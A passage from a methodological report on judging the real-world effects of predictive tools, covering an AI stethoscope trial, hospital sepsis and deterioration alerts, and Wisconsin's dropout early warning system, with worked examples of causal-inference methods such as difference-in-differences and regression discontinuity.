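Randomisation does not protect these ratios from bias. The trial randomly assigned stethoscopes to practices, but clinicians chose which patients to examine with them, and they tend to listen to the heart when they suspect a problem with it. The matched patient at a control practice may have come about a sore knee. A reader commenting on Lumley's article noted that examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. Matching can account for these differences because they are in the records, but it can't account for symptoms that nobody recorded.

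Such a symptom could produce a ratio this large even if the device were useless. Suppose that, among patients of the same age and medical history, clinicians diagnose heart failure in 4% of those who are breathless and 1% of those who are not. If 80% of examined patients are breathless but only 20% of their matched controls are, the diagnosis rates will be 3.4% and 1.6%, a ratio of 2.1.

The researchers could also link records for only about half of the examined patients. If the patients without linked records differed from those with them, the ratios might not describe examined patients in general.

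The public heard the per-protocol results first, when the researchers presented them at a conference in August 2025 and the BBC and the *Guardian* reported a success. The trial had already ended, and StatsChat points out that only the analysis had changed when the full paper appeared. The paper put the intention-to-treat result first, but the manufacturer, Eko Health, led its announcement, *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), with the higher detection among examined patients.

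Extra diagnoses are only an early step towards better health. Digital Health reports that blood tests or scans found no heart failure in two-thirds of the people the stethoscope had flagged as suspected cases.

### What an estimate among compliers adds

There is a way to estimate the effect on examined patients that keeps the benefit of randomisation. In this trial, the compliers are the patients whom clinicians would examine with the AI stethoscope if their practice had one, and would not if it didn't. The effect on them is

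(effect of supplying the tool on outcomes) ÷ (effect of supplying the tool on the share of patients examined)

In the first row of the invented example, supplying the tool adds 5 diagnoses per 100,000 patients and raises the share examined from 0 to 1%. Dividing 0.00005 by 0.01 gives 0.005, or five extra diagnoses per 1,000 examined patients. This matches the example, where diagnoses among those 1,000 patients rose from 5 to 10. The method never compares examined patients with unexamined ones, so it doesn't matter that clinicians chose whom to examine.

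The formula requires that supplying the stethoscope affect only the patients examined with it, which is doubtful here. Practices with the stethoscope also received training, a guideline on what to do about positive results, and emails reporting how many patients with positive results they had referred. If all this made clinicians more alert to heart failure in everyone, the extra diagnoses would be counted as an effect of using the stethoscope.

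Low uptake also makes the effect per examined patient harder to estimate, because dividing by the small share of patients examined magnifies any error. The trial's figures imply that practices would have diagnosed heart failure in about 2 per 1,000 registered patients without the stethoscope. At that rate, the confidence interval for the effect of supplying it runs from 0.28 fewer diagnoses per 1,000 registered patients to 0.04 more. Dividing by 1.8% gives a range from about 16 fewer to 2 more per 1,000 examined patients. The device is unlikely to have prevented diagnoses, so the lower end probably reflects chance or differences between practices.

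The upper end is more useful, because it casts doubt on the per-protocol result. Examined patients were older and less healthy than average, so clinicians might have diagnosed heart failure in 6 per 1,000 of them in a year without the stethoscope. A ratio of 2.33 would then mean 8 extra diagnoses per 1,000, or 4 if follow-up averaged only six months. Both exceed the upper limit of 2. A ratio near the bottom of the per-protocol interval would fit within that limit, but 2.33 is probably too high, unless practices with the stethoscope somehow diagnosed less heart failure among everyone else.

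Even a precise estimate among compliers would apply only to the kind of patient clinicians chose to examine. It would not show the effect of examining everyone over 60, for example.

### Why the two trials might have had different results

The tools differed in so many ways that comparing the trials cannot show which difference mattered:

| | Electrocardiogram alert | AI stethoscope |
|---|---|---|
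| How it reaches a patient | Software scores the ECG and alerts the physician | A clinician chooses to use the device |
| People in the main analysis | Patients with an ECG | Everyone registered with a practice |
| What can follow a warning | Hospital treatment, including intensive care | A blood test, then a scan and a specialist |
| Risk without the tool | 4.3% died within 90 days | About 0.2% had a new heart failure diagnosis in a year |
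| Main outcome | Death | A recorded diagnosis |

Most people have attributed the stethoscope's result to low uptake. Medcalf's article, from the university that led the trial, says the main reason diagnoses did not increase was that many physicians did not use the device consistently. Low use certainly limited what the stethoscope could achieve across whole practices. However, the trial did not test whether more use would have led to many more diagnoses, so the answer depends on how far one trusts the per-protocol analysis. The trial also did not test whether connecting the device to the record system would have increased use, as clinicians thought it would.

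Pillay supports this explanation with an American trial of ECG software, which placed its results in patients' records and had near-complete uptake. Taj, Osman and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) that the trial randomised care teams at 45 primary care sites, and that clinicians newly diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the software and 1.6% without it. Like the stethoscope trial, it took place in primary care and measured diagnoses, so a tool can succeed in that setting and on that outcome. But it included only patients who had an ECG, so the software could assess all of them. The increase would have looked much smaller if the researchers had counted everyone registered at those sites.

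The care that follows a warning could matter as much as uptake. A hospital physician can respond to an alert within minutes, but Kelshiker and colleagues note in their protocol that only 10% of patients in Britain with suspected heart failure complete the recommended series of tests and appointments on time. Some patients the stethoscope correctly flagged may therefore still have been waiting for a diagnosis when the trial ended. Taj and colleagues conclude from nine studies that the benefit of clinical AI seems to depend as much on who receives alerts and what they do about them as on how well the model ranks patients. That conclusion also comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

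The higher risk in Taiwan made an effect easier to detect, because the same percentage reduction prevents more deaths when more patients would otherwise die. The choice of outcome is a less likely explanation, since a tool that finds disease should increase diagnoses more easily than it prevents deaths.

Researchers could test some of these explanations. They could give AI stethoscopes to every practice in a trial and connect the devices to the record system in a random half of the practices. If use rose but diagnoses did not, poor uptake would not have been the main problem. In hospitals, they could randomly send each ECG warning either to the patient's physician alone or to both the physician and an intensive care team, which would show whether a faster response saves more lives.

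## Sepsis and deterioration alerts: estimates without randomisation

Hospitals often switch on an alert for every patient at once, which leaves no randomised control group. Studies of three American warning systems each used a different comparison instead. Kaiser Permanente's researchers compared patients with those at hospitals still waiting for the alert. Researchers in San Diego compared deaths with a forecast of how many would have occurred without the alert. The study of the third system, TREWS, compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts they did not. The studies reported similar reductions in deaths, of 16%, 17% and 19% respectively, but the TREWS figure does not estimate the effect of deployment, because the system was in use for both groups.

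### Kaiser Permanente: one hospital after another

Kaiser Permanente owns 21 hospitals in northern California. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor uses vital signs, laboratory tests and medical history to calculate each ward patient's risk of deterioration. Deterioration means death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The monitor raises an alert when the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%. At that threshold, it predicts about half of deteriorations and raises one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

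Nurses working remotely, rather than ward staff, see the alerts. They check the patient's record and call a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician. Kaiser staffed the rapid-response posts day and night and gave those nurses no regular patients. The effect of deployment therefore depends on the nurses' work as well as the model's predictions.

After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced its deterioration alert system at the other 19 in stages between August 2016 and January 2019. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020) identified 43,949 hospitalisations in which a patient's risk reached the alert threshold. The system was live for 15,487 of them. For the other 28,462, the researchers used the records to work out when it would have raised an alert. Within 30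 days of the real or hypothetical alert, 15.8% of patients had died when the system was live and 20.4% when it was not.

Part of that gap could come from timing. The comparison group's hospital stays were earlier on average, and some took place in the year before the first hospital started using the system. Any general improvement in care over those years would make the system look more effective than it was. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of a rapid-response system in 292 Australian hospitals, where mortality was already falling before the system was introduced.

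### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences is a method that removes a trend shared by all the hospitals. In this invented example, one group of hospitals switches on an alert at the start of the second year:

| Deaths after a real or hypothetical alert | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that switch on the system | 20% | 15% |
| Hospitals still waiting | 19% | 17% |

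Deaths fell by 5 percentage points in the first group and by 2 in the second, so the estimated effect is

(15 − 20) − (17 − 19) = −3 percentage points

A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the system's effect at the full 5 points. Comparing the groups only in the second year would have put it at just 2 points, because the hospitals that adopted the system first started with a higher death rate.

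The method assumes parallel trends, which here means that the death rate in the first group would also have fallen by 2 points, to 18%, without the system. Researchers can't check this for the second year, but they can check whether death rates in the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The assumption fails if something else, such as the number of nurses on the wards, changes only in the hospitals that start using the system. It can also fail if managers start with hospitals that have just had an unusually bad year, because their death rates would probably have improved anyway.

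With 19 hospitals and many starting dates, Escobar and colleagues used a statistical model instead of four averages:

log(risk of death) = hospital effect + time trend + β × live + patient characteristics

"Live" is 1 if the hospital had switched on the system and 0 otherwise. The hospital effect accounts for lasting differences between hospitals, and the time trend is a smooth curve that all hospitals share. The relative risk, e^β, was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The invented example gives the same ratio, (15 ÷ 20) ÷ (17 ÷ 19). The estimated effect averaged over all ward patients, including those who never triggered an alert, is 3.0 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations (1.2 to 4.8).

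Staggered introductions can also bias estimates when the effect changes over time, because hospitals already using the system help to determine the time trend. Suppose the system cuts mortality by 2 percentage points in a hospital's first year and by 4 in its second. When another hospital starts using it a year later, mortality there falls by 2 points, but mortality at the first hospital falls by another 2 points in the same year. Comparing the two would give an estimated effect of zero. If the effect faded instead of growing, the same comparison would exaggerate it. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each hospital that starts using the system only with those still waiting, but Escobar and colleagues assumed a constant effect.

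### How convincing the Kaiser result is

Kaiser started with the three hospitals where it expected the most deteriorating patients, and randomised the order of only those three. The order of the other 16 depended on geography and on when implementation teams were available. Taj and colleagues rate the study at moderate risk of bias because hospitals with better computing or rapid-response staffing may have gone live sooner. A lasting difference between hospitals would not bias the result, since the statistical model adjusts for it. The greater danger is that some hospitals were already improving faster than others when their turn came.

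A general improvement in care should also have helped patients who never reached the alert threshold, but their risk of death was only 3% lower when the system was live, a difference that could easily be chance. This result makes it more likely that the alerts themselves reduced deaths, and it gives no sign that responding to alerts led staff to neglect other patients. However, patients without alerts were 6% less likely to enter intensive care, so something besides the alerts may have been changing.

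It is harder to explain how the alerts may have saved lives. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, what treatment patients received or how often their care directives changed. Patients were less likely to die without a referral for palliative care, but that would not explain why fewer died. The researchers could not see exactly what clinicians did after each alert, so they may have missed the reason. They acknowledge that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could have reduced deaths instead.

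The study counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, which may also have made the system look slightly more effective than it was. By the last weeks every hospital was using the system, so if follow-up ended with the study, roughly 1,000 patients in the intervention group would have been counted this way. Even if the researchers missed every death among them, the relative risk would rise only to about 0.91, so missed deaths could not explain the whole result.

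Kaiser had to introduce the system in stages, so it could have removed much of the doubt by randomising the order in which all 19 hospitals received it. This design is called a stepped-wedge trial. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for one in South Korea, but the trial has no results yet.

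A hospital can also use its own wards as controls. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), a review, describes a Canadian study of the deterioration alert CHARTwatch. The study compared changes over time on general medicine wards that received the alert with changes on subspecialty wards that did not. The wards share a building and managers, but they treat different illnesses, so a bad flu season, for example, could affect one group more than the other.

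### COMPOSER: comparing deaths with a forecast

The University of California San Diego switched on its sepsis model, COMPOSER, at both of its emergency departments on 7 December 2022, which left neither department without the model as a comparison. COMPOSER predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within four hours, and its AUC in emergency departments is about 0.94. When a nurse opens the chart of a high-risk patient, an alert asks the nurse to choose a response, such as notifying a physician immediately.

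Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, evaluated it with an interrupted time series. This design uses the pattern of outcomes before a change to predict what would have happened afterwards without it. The researchers had data on 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before launch and 1,152 from the five months after. Their model for each month was roughly

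death rate = underlying level + measured factors + random variation

The underlying level can drift up or down, and its rate of drift can change. The measured factors include patients' age and severity of illness, COVID-19 infections, the season and how busy the departments were. The method is Bayesian, so the researchers started with assumptions about how likely different values were and updated them with data. One starting assumption was that many of the measured factors might have no effect. After fitting the model to the earlier months, the researchers simulated 1,000 versions of the five months after launch as they might have gone without COMPOSER. The average of those versions is the forecast, and their spread gives its uncertainty.

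| Result | Before launch | Forecast without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received all the recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The death rate was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), which amounts to 22 fewer deaths. Only 0.8 points of that was a fall from the earlier rate, and the other 1.1 points came from a predicted rise in deaths. That prediction may be right, because the five months included a winter, when more patients with sepsis die. However, the earlier data covered only two winters, both during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the forecasting model had little data for predicting an ordinary one. The result for recommended care is more robust because its forecast hardly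 differs from the earlier rate.

The interval also looks too narrow. If the true death rate was 11.4%, chance could easily put the observed rate among 1,152 patients up to 1.8 points above or below it. The published interval extends only 1.6 points either way, although it should also cover uncertainty about the forecast. The reported P value of 0.014 therefore understates how plausible chance is as an explanation.

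COMPOSER may also have changed which patients the study counted. The researchers' definition of sepsis required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so it depended partly on what doctors did. If alerts led doctors to test and treat milder cases, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no one. The number of patients who met the definition rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9. If all the extra patients were mild cases who survived, the death rate among the rest would be 10.5%, and about half of the estimated benefit would disappear. This is only a possibility. Infections are more common in winter, which could also explain the increase, and the severity of patients' illness hardly changed.

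The changes in treatment seem too small to explain 22 fewer deaths. Only about 21 more patients than forecast received antibiotics on time, and most of them would probably have survived anyway. Some patients may have received antibiotics earlier within the time limit, and more received enough fluids, but these changes would have to be very effective to explain the rest of the reduction.

Other events in those months could have affected deaths too. Boussina and colleagues say no other quality improvement project was under way, but they had no emergency department without COMPOSER to compare with. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Nurses' training had begun before launch. If it had already improved care, the forecast would have been too low and the study would have understated the benefit.

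The researchers also compared patients according to how nurses answered the alert. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, patients whose nurse chose to notify a physician received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than patients whose nurse gave no answer. Boussina and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the fall in deaths. But patients whose nurse answered that no infection was suspected also received antibiotics about 13 hours sooner, a difference just short of statistical significance. That answer is unlikely to speed up antibiotics, so the nurses who gave no answer were probably dealing with different patients or working in different conditions, and the adjustment had not removed those differences.

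### TREWS: comparing prompt responses with slow ones

The study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals, relied entirely on a non-randomised comparison. According to Taj and colleagues, Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the patients with confirmed alerts (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

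TREWS was running for everyone in the study, so the comparison at best estimates

E[Y(prompt response)] − E[Y(no prompt response)]

among patients with sepsis who had an alert. This can differ widely from the deployment effect. Suppose clinicians promptly confirm alerts only for patients whom they already suspect of having sepsis. Early treatment may save many of those patients, but they would have received it without TREWS, so deploying the system would save nobody. TREWS could also help in ways this comparison would miss. A patient whose alert a clinician confirms after four hours might have waited ten without the system, but the study would put that patient in the group without a prompt response.

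Even as an estimate of the effect of responding promptly, the comparison can mislead, because clinicians do not choose which alerts to confirm at random. In this invented example, a prompt response makes no difference to anyone:

| Patients | Deaths with a prompt response | Deaths without one |
|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Unusual symptoms | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
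| All | 14 of 110 (12.7%) | 16 of 90 (17.8%) |

Prompt responses appear to reduce deaths by 5 percentage points only because clinicians recognise typical cases sooner and those patients are less likely to die. This confounding by clinician response can also make prompt responses look harmful if clinicians hurry to the sickest patients. Taj and colleagues judge the study at serious risk of bias, noting that staffing levels and the course of a patient's illness could also affect how quickly clinicians confirm an alert.

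A further bias arises because a patient has to live long enough for someone to confirm the alert. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients die before any clinician could respond. Clinicians promptly confirm the alerts of 60% of the survivors, chosen at random. Later, 15% of the survivors die, whether or not they got a prompt response. The death rate is 15% with a prompt response but 17.1% without one, because all 10 early deaths are counted in the group without a prompt response. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, since patients in the prompt group could not have died before confirmation. The bias in the TREWS study may be smaller than in this example, because few patients probably die so soon after an alert.

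Adams and colleagues partly guarded against these problems by including only patients who had not yet received antibiotics when the alert fired, so patients already under treatment could not distort the comparison. They also adjusted for severity of illness, which should remove much of the bias caused by clinicians responding faster to sicker patients. Gao and colleagues report that the study linked TREWS to a 1.85-hour reduction in the median time to the first antibiotic order, and ordering antibiotics sooner could plausibly save lives. Boussina and colleagues find the data "compelling" despite the lack of randomisation.

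These points make a benefit from prompt treatment more believable but do not establish it. Severity scores may not record whether a patient's symptoms were typical or how busy the ward was. The shorter time to antibiotics does not rule out confounding either, because clinicians who recognise a clear case of sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly.

### Target trial emulation

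Researchers can find many such problems in advance through target trial emulation. They first describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, and then state how their data will stand in for each part of it. Doing this for TREWS produces two different trials:

| | Trial of deployment | Trial of prompt responses | TREWS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Everyone at the participating hospitals | Patients without antibiotics whose alert has just fired | The same, but only those identified as having sepsis |
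| Comparison | TREWS or no TREWS | Response within three hours or later | Response within three hours or later |
| How patients enter a group | Chance decides which hospitals get TREWS | Chance decides when the alert fires | Clinicians' behaviour decides over the next three hours |
| What it estimates | Deployment effect | Effect of a prompt response | Effect of a prompt response, plus any bias |

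A clinician who receives an alert does not know whether the patient has sepsis, and may give unnecessary antibiotics to someone who doesn't. As the first row shows, the TREWS and COMPOSER studies left out patients without sepsis, so neither could measure that harm. The Kaiser study was better in this respect because it included every patient who reached the alert threshold, and separately analysed patients who did not reach it.

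The third row shows where immortal time comes from. In a trial, patients would enter a group at the moment of the alert, but in the TREWS study their group depends on the next three hours. One solution is to copy each patient into both groups when the alert fires. The copy in the prompt group leaves if three hours pass without confirmation, and the copy in the other group leaves if a clinician confirms the alert within that time. The analysis then gives more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those who left. A patient who dies after one hour without confirmation counts as a death in both groups, because their care was still consistent with either one. In the example with 10 early deaths, this would remove the false benefit, since both groups would have a death rate of about 15.9%.

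This technique cannot account for characteristics missing from the records, so clinicians' choices could still bias the result. It also cannot show the effect of deploying TREWS, because the study examined how promptly clinicians responded to alerts. Measuring the effect of deployment would require data from hospitals without TREWS, or from the same hospitals before they had it.

### What randomised trials have found

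Escobar and colleagues report that in an earlier trial of deterioration alerts, by Kollef and colleagues, patients whose alerts went to clinicians left hospital sooner but were just as likely to die or enter intensive care. Kaiser's better result may be due to its dedicated nurses.

A more recent trial, of the CONCERN early warning system, had a much more favourable result. CONCERN predicts deterioration from the way nurses keep records, because nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on the patient more often and write more notes. It turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon that everyone on the patient's team can see. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units and analysed 60,893 hospital stays (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025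 (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

The hazard ratio for death with CONCERN was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), a reduction more than twice as large as Kaiser's. This is surprising, because CONCERN only added an icon and the hospitals kept their existing procedures for responding to deterioration. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one death prevented for every 250 patients.

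The way the researchers counted deaths may explain part of the result. Their analysis stopped at each patient's first adverse event, and the published death rates match the number of patients for whom that event was death (181 with CONCERN and 265 without). A patient who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care was apparently not counted as a death. Such transfers were 25% more common with CONCERN. They may well have saved lives, but they would have lowered this count even if they had saved nobody. Comparing all deaths in hospital, including those that followed another adverse event, would avoid the problem.

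Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any adverse event. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders, this exclusion would have removed more dying patients from the CONCERN group than from the control group. Randomisation cannot prevent biases like these, because they come from events after it.

The researchers had planned to compare whole units, but compared individual patients instead because many patients moved between units with and without CONCERN. They attributed each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The control group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had 9, so more deaths would be expected in the control group. The hazard ratio accounts for this difference, but the figure of one death prevented per 250 patients does not.

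The randomised trials of sepsis alerts have been much smaller. Taj and colleagues describe a Thai trial by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) that compared a machine-learning alert with a conventional one in 574 patients. With the machine-learning alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, and 60% did with the conventional one, but the median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter.

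Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one American centre. In the intervention group, physicians saw a warning in the patient's record and a pharmacist received an automatic message. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in this group and 3.0 hours in the control group. Over the following four weeks, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. The trial was too small to show whether the warnings prevent deaths. Confirming a fall in mortality as large as the one estimated for COMPOSER, from 11.4% to 9.5%, would need about 4,100 patients per group.

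Tarabichi and colleagues tested a sepsis model sold by Epic. The same model did badly when University of Michigan researchers checked its predictions against patients' records, and Boussina and colleagues call its false alarm rate there unacceptably high. The Michigan study measured only the model's accuracy, not the effect of using it. COMPOSER is far more accurate, but the evidence that it saves lives is weaker than the evidence that Epic's model speeds up treatment.

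## Wisconsin schools: comparing students on either side of a risk threshold

A risk threshold can provide a comparison group even when an organisation uses a model for everyone, because people just above and just below the threshold have almost the same predicted risk but the organisation treats them differently. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses this comparison to evaluate Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted which students would fail to finish high school on time. The system ranked students well, but its effect on graduation remains unclear.

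### What schools saw

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched its dropout early warning system in 2012. According to Wisconsin DPI's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, most students who drop out do so in the last two years of high school but show signs of trouble earlier. The department therefore wanted schools to step in during the middle grades. The models used more than 40 facts about each student and school, including attendance, suspensions, test scores, family income and race.

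According to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, schools received a score from 0 to 100 for each student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, a margin of error, and a label. Students were "high risk" if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, and "low risk" if their score minus the margin was above 78.5. The rest were "moderate risk". About 11% of students had the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one.

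Perdomo and colleagues checked the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders against graduation records and found an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The scores were poorly calibrated. They underestimated students' chances of graduating, and did so by more for White students. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, White students had scores of about 35 and other students about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White students before other students at equal risk.

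The department advised schools to prioritize high-risk students. But it did not specify what help to give them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The same label might have led to tutoring in one school, counselling in another and nothing in a third.

### How regression discontinuity works

Comparing all high-risk students with all moderate-risk students would make the label look harmful. The high-risk students' graduation rate was at least 13 percentage points lower, but they were already less likely to graduate before they were labelled. Regression discontinuity avoids this by comparing only students close to the cutoff. If one student's score plus margin is 78.4 and another's is 78.6, their predicted risks barely differ, but only the first is labelled high risk.

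Researchers take students within a narrow band around the cutoff and fit one line to the graduation rates below it and another to the rates above it. They extend both lines to the cutoff and measure the gap. If X is the score plus margin, c is the cutoff and Y is 1 for students who graduate on time, the gap is

E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | X = c] = lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x]

The left side is the average effect of the high-risk label, instead of the moderate one, on students exactly at the cutoff. On the right, the first limit is the graduation rate as scores rise towards the cutoff, and the second is the rate as they fall towards it. These invented figures show the calculation:

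| Score plus margin | Label | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points below the cutoff | High risk | 82% |
| 1 point below | High risk | 83% |
| 1 point above | Moderate risk | 81% |
| 2 points above | Moderate risk | 82% |

On each side, graduation rises by 1 percentage point for every point of score. Extending the lines to the cutoff gives 84% with the high-risk label and 80% with the moderate-risk one, so the high-risk label raises graduation by 4 points. Averaging the two rows on each side would give a difference of only 1 point, because the moderate-risk students were already more likely to graduate.

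The method assumes that graduation rates would change smoothly through the cutoff if every student had the same label. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, identify manipulation as the most important threat to this assumption. For example, if counsellors could lower the scores of students whose parents had asked for help, those students would cluster just below the cutoff, and they might differ from the students just above it in ways that affect graduation.

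Manipulation seems unlikely in Wisconsin, where the department calculated the scores from official records. Perdomo and colleagues found no unusual cluster of students on either side of the cutoff. Students on the two sides also had similar attendance, family income and rates of disability.

### The estimated effect on graduation

At the cutoff, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label could have had no effect or slightly lowered graduation. The moderate-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1).

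The estimate for the high-risk label also depends on how close to the cutoff students have to be:

| Maximum distance from the cutoff | Students | Estimated effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 952 | 5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| 1 point (main analysis) | 1,888 | 4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| 2 points | 3,461 | 2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |

A wider band includes more students, which makes the estimate more precise but more dependent on the assumption that graduation rates follow a straight line. Doubling the band halves the estimate, so the figure of about 5 points deserves little weight. Perdomo and colleagues consider their conclusions largely insensitive to the band's width, which is true of the conclusion that the effect is uncertain but not of the estimate itself.

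The main analysis used 1,888 of the 215,000 students, fewer than 1%. Even a trial that randomly assigned the two labels to those students would have had an interval only about half as wide. Regression discontinuity is less precise because it has to estimate the slope of the line on each side of the cutoff as well as the gap between the lines. It would need roughly four times as many students near the cutoff to match the trial's precision.

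If every high-risk student had benefited by 4.8 points, the state's graduation rate would have risen by only about half a point, or roughly 340 more graduates in a year group of 65,000.

Schools may not have looked at the scores, which could explain a small effect. About two-thirds of districts logged in each year, and the analysis included only students from districts that did so regularly. But the log-in records begin in 2018, and the students in the study had left eighth grade by 2017, so the records cannot show whether anyone looked at these students' labels in time to help them.

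### What the jump leaves out

Of the students labeled high-risk, those at the cutoff were among the least at risk. The label might have helped students with much lower scores more, because they had more room to improve, or less, because tutoring could not solve their problems. Cattaneo and Titiunik point out that estimating effects away from the cutoff with this design requires further assumptions.

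The comparison also does not estimate the deployment effect, because students on both sides of the cutoff attended schools that had the system. Suppose a principal sees a long list of high-risk students and hires another counsellor, who helps everyone. Graduation rates would rise on both sides of the cutoff, with no jump at the cutoff itself. Schools could also set their own thresholds, and a counsellor who read the scores instead of the labels would have had little reason to treat students at 78.4 and 78.6 differently.

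The jump can also exaggerate the benefit. If counsellors take time from moderate-risk students to help high-risk ones, graduation might rise by 3 points in the high-risk group and fall by 2 in the moderate-risk group, making the jump 5 points. Applied to the 11% of students labelled high risk, that jump would suggest a statewide gain of 0.55 points. The actual gain would be 0.21 points, because the high-risk group would add 0.33 points to the statewide rate and the 6% of students labelled moderate risk would subtract 0.12.

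Randomising whole schools would capture all of these effects. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial of a different early warning system in 73 schools in the Midwest. After a year, slightly fewer students were chronically absent in schools with the system, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. It was too short to measure the effect on graduation.

The jump does include any harm from the label itself. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former Milwaukee student said schools were "already labeling" children instead of giving them a chance. If the label discouraged students or lowered teachers' expectations, the extra help may have been more effective than estimated. With records of who received help, researchers could divide the jump in graduation by the jump in the share of students helped,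 the same calculation as for compliers in the stethoscope trial. But this would assume the label affected students only through the help they received.

Statewide graduation figures don't show whether the system affected graduation either. In a letter to district administrators, Wisconsin DPI announced that it was pausing the system from 12 October 2023 while it explored tools to meet schools' current needs. In 2024–25, 92% of students graduated on time, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. Those students had started high school in 2021, when the system was still running, so their graduation rate doesn't show how well schools do without it.

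### Whether schools needed individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state could have directed help just as well without predicting anything about individual students. They trained one model on all their data and another only on data about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. The published comparison implies an AUC of about 0.89 for the full model and 0.80 for the school-and-district model.

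Among the 11% of students whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the school-and-district model rated most at risk. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If help adds 5 points to the chance of graduating for any student whose chance isn't already close to 100%, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates.

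The argument depends on help having the same effect on everyone. If help instead prevented one in eight dropouts, individual scores would be worth having. Each model would select about 7,150 students from a year group of 65,000, and help would produce about 350 extra graduates in the full model's group and 290 in the school-and-district model's group. But the students in the second group had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they might respond better to help. The study has no data on which students benefit most.

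A model that uses only school and district information misses some struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of students fell outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. These students may have less need to be flagged, since their schools have more resources and fewer students competing for help.

The two models perform similarly because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race, so knowing a student's school reveals a lot about the student. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. About 70% of students at these schools graduate on time, and raising that to the state average of 90% would lift the statewide rate by about 0.7 points. That is slightly more than the half-point gain that would have resulted if the high-risk label had raised every high-risk student's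 chance of graduating on time by 4.8 points.

These figures are a good reason to direct money to schools with low graduation rates, where it could pay for smaller classes or better facilities as well as help for individuals. They don't show that such spending would work, because the study did not test any school improvements. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding interventions that reliably change students' lives, since identifying who needs help is comparatively easy. They warn against assuming the same pattern holds in places with a very different population, such as New York City.

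### Models that learn from earlier cases

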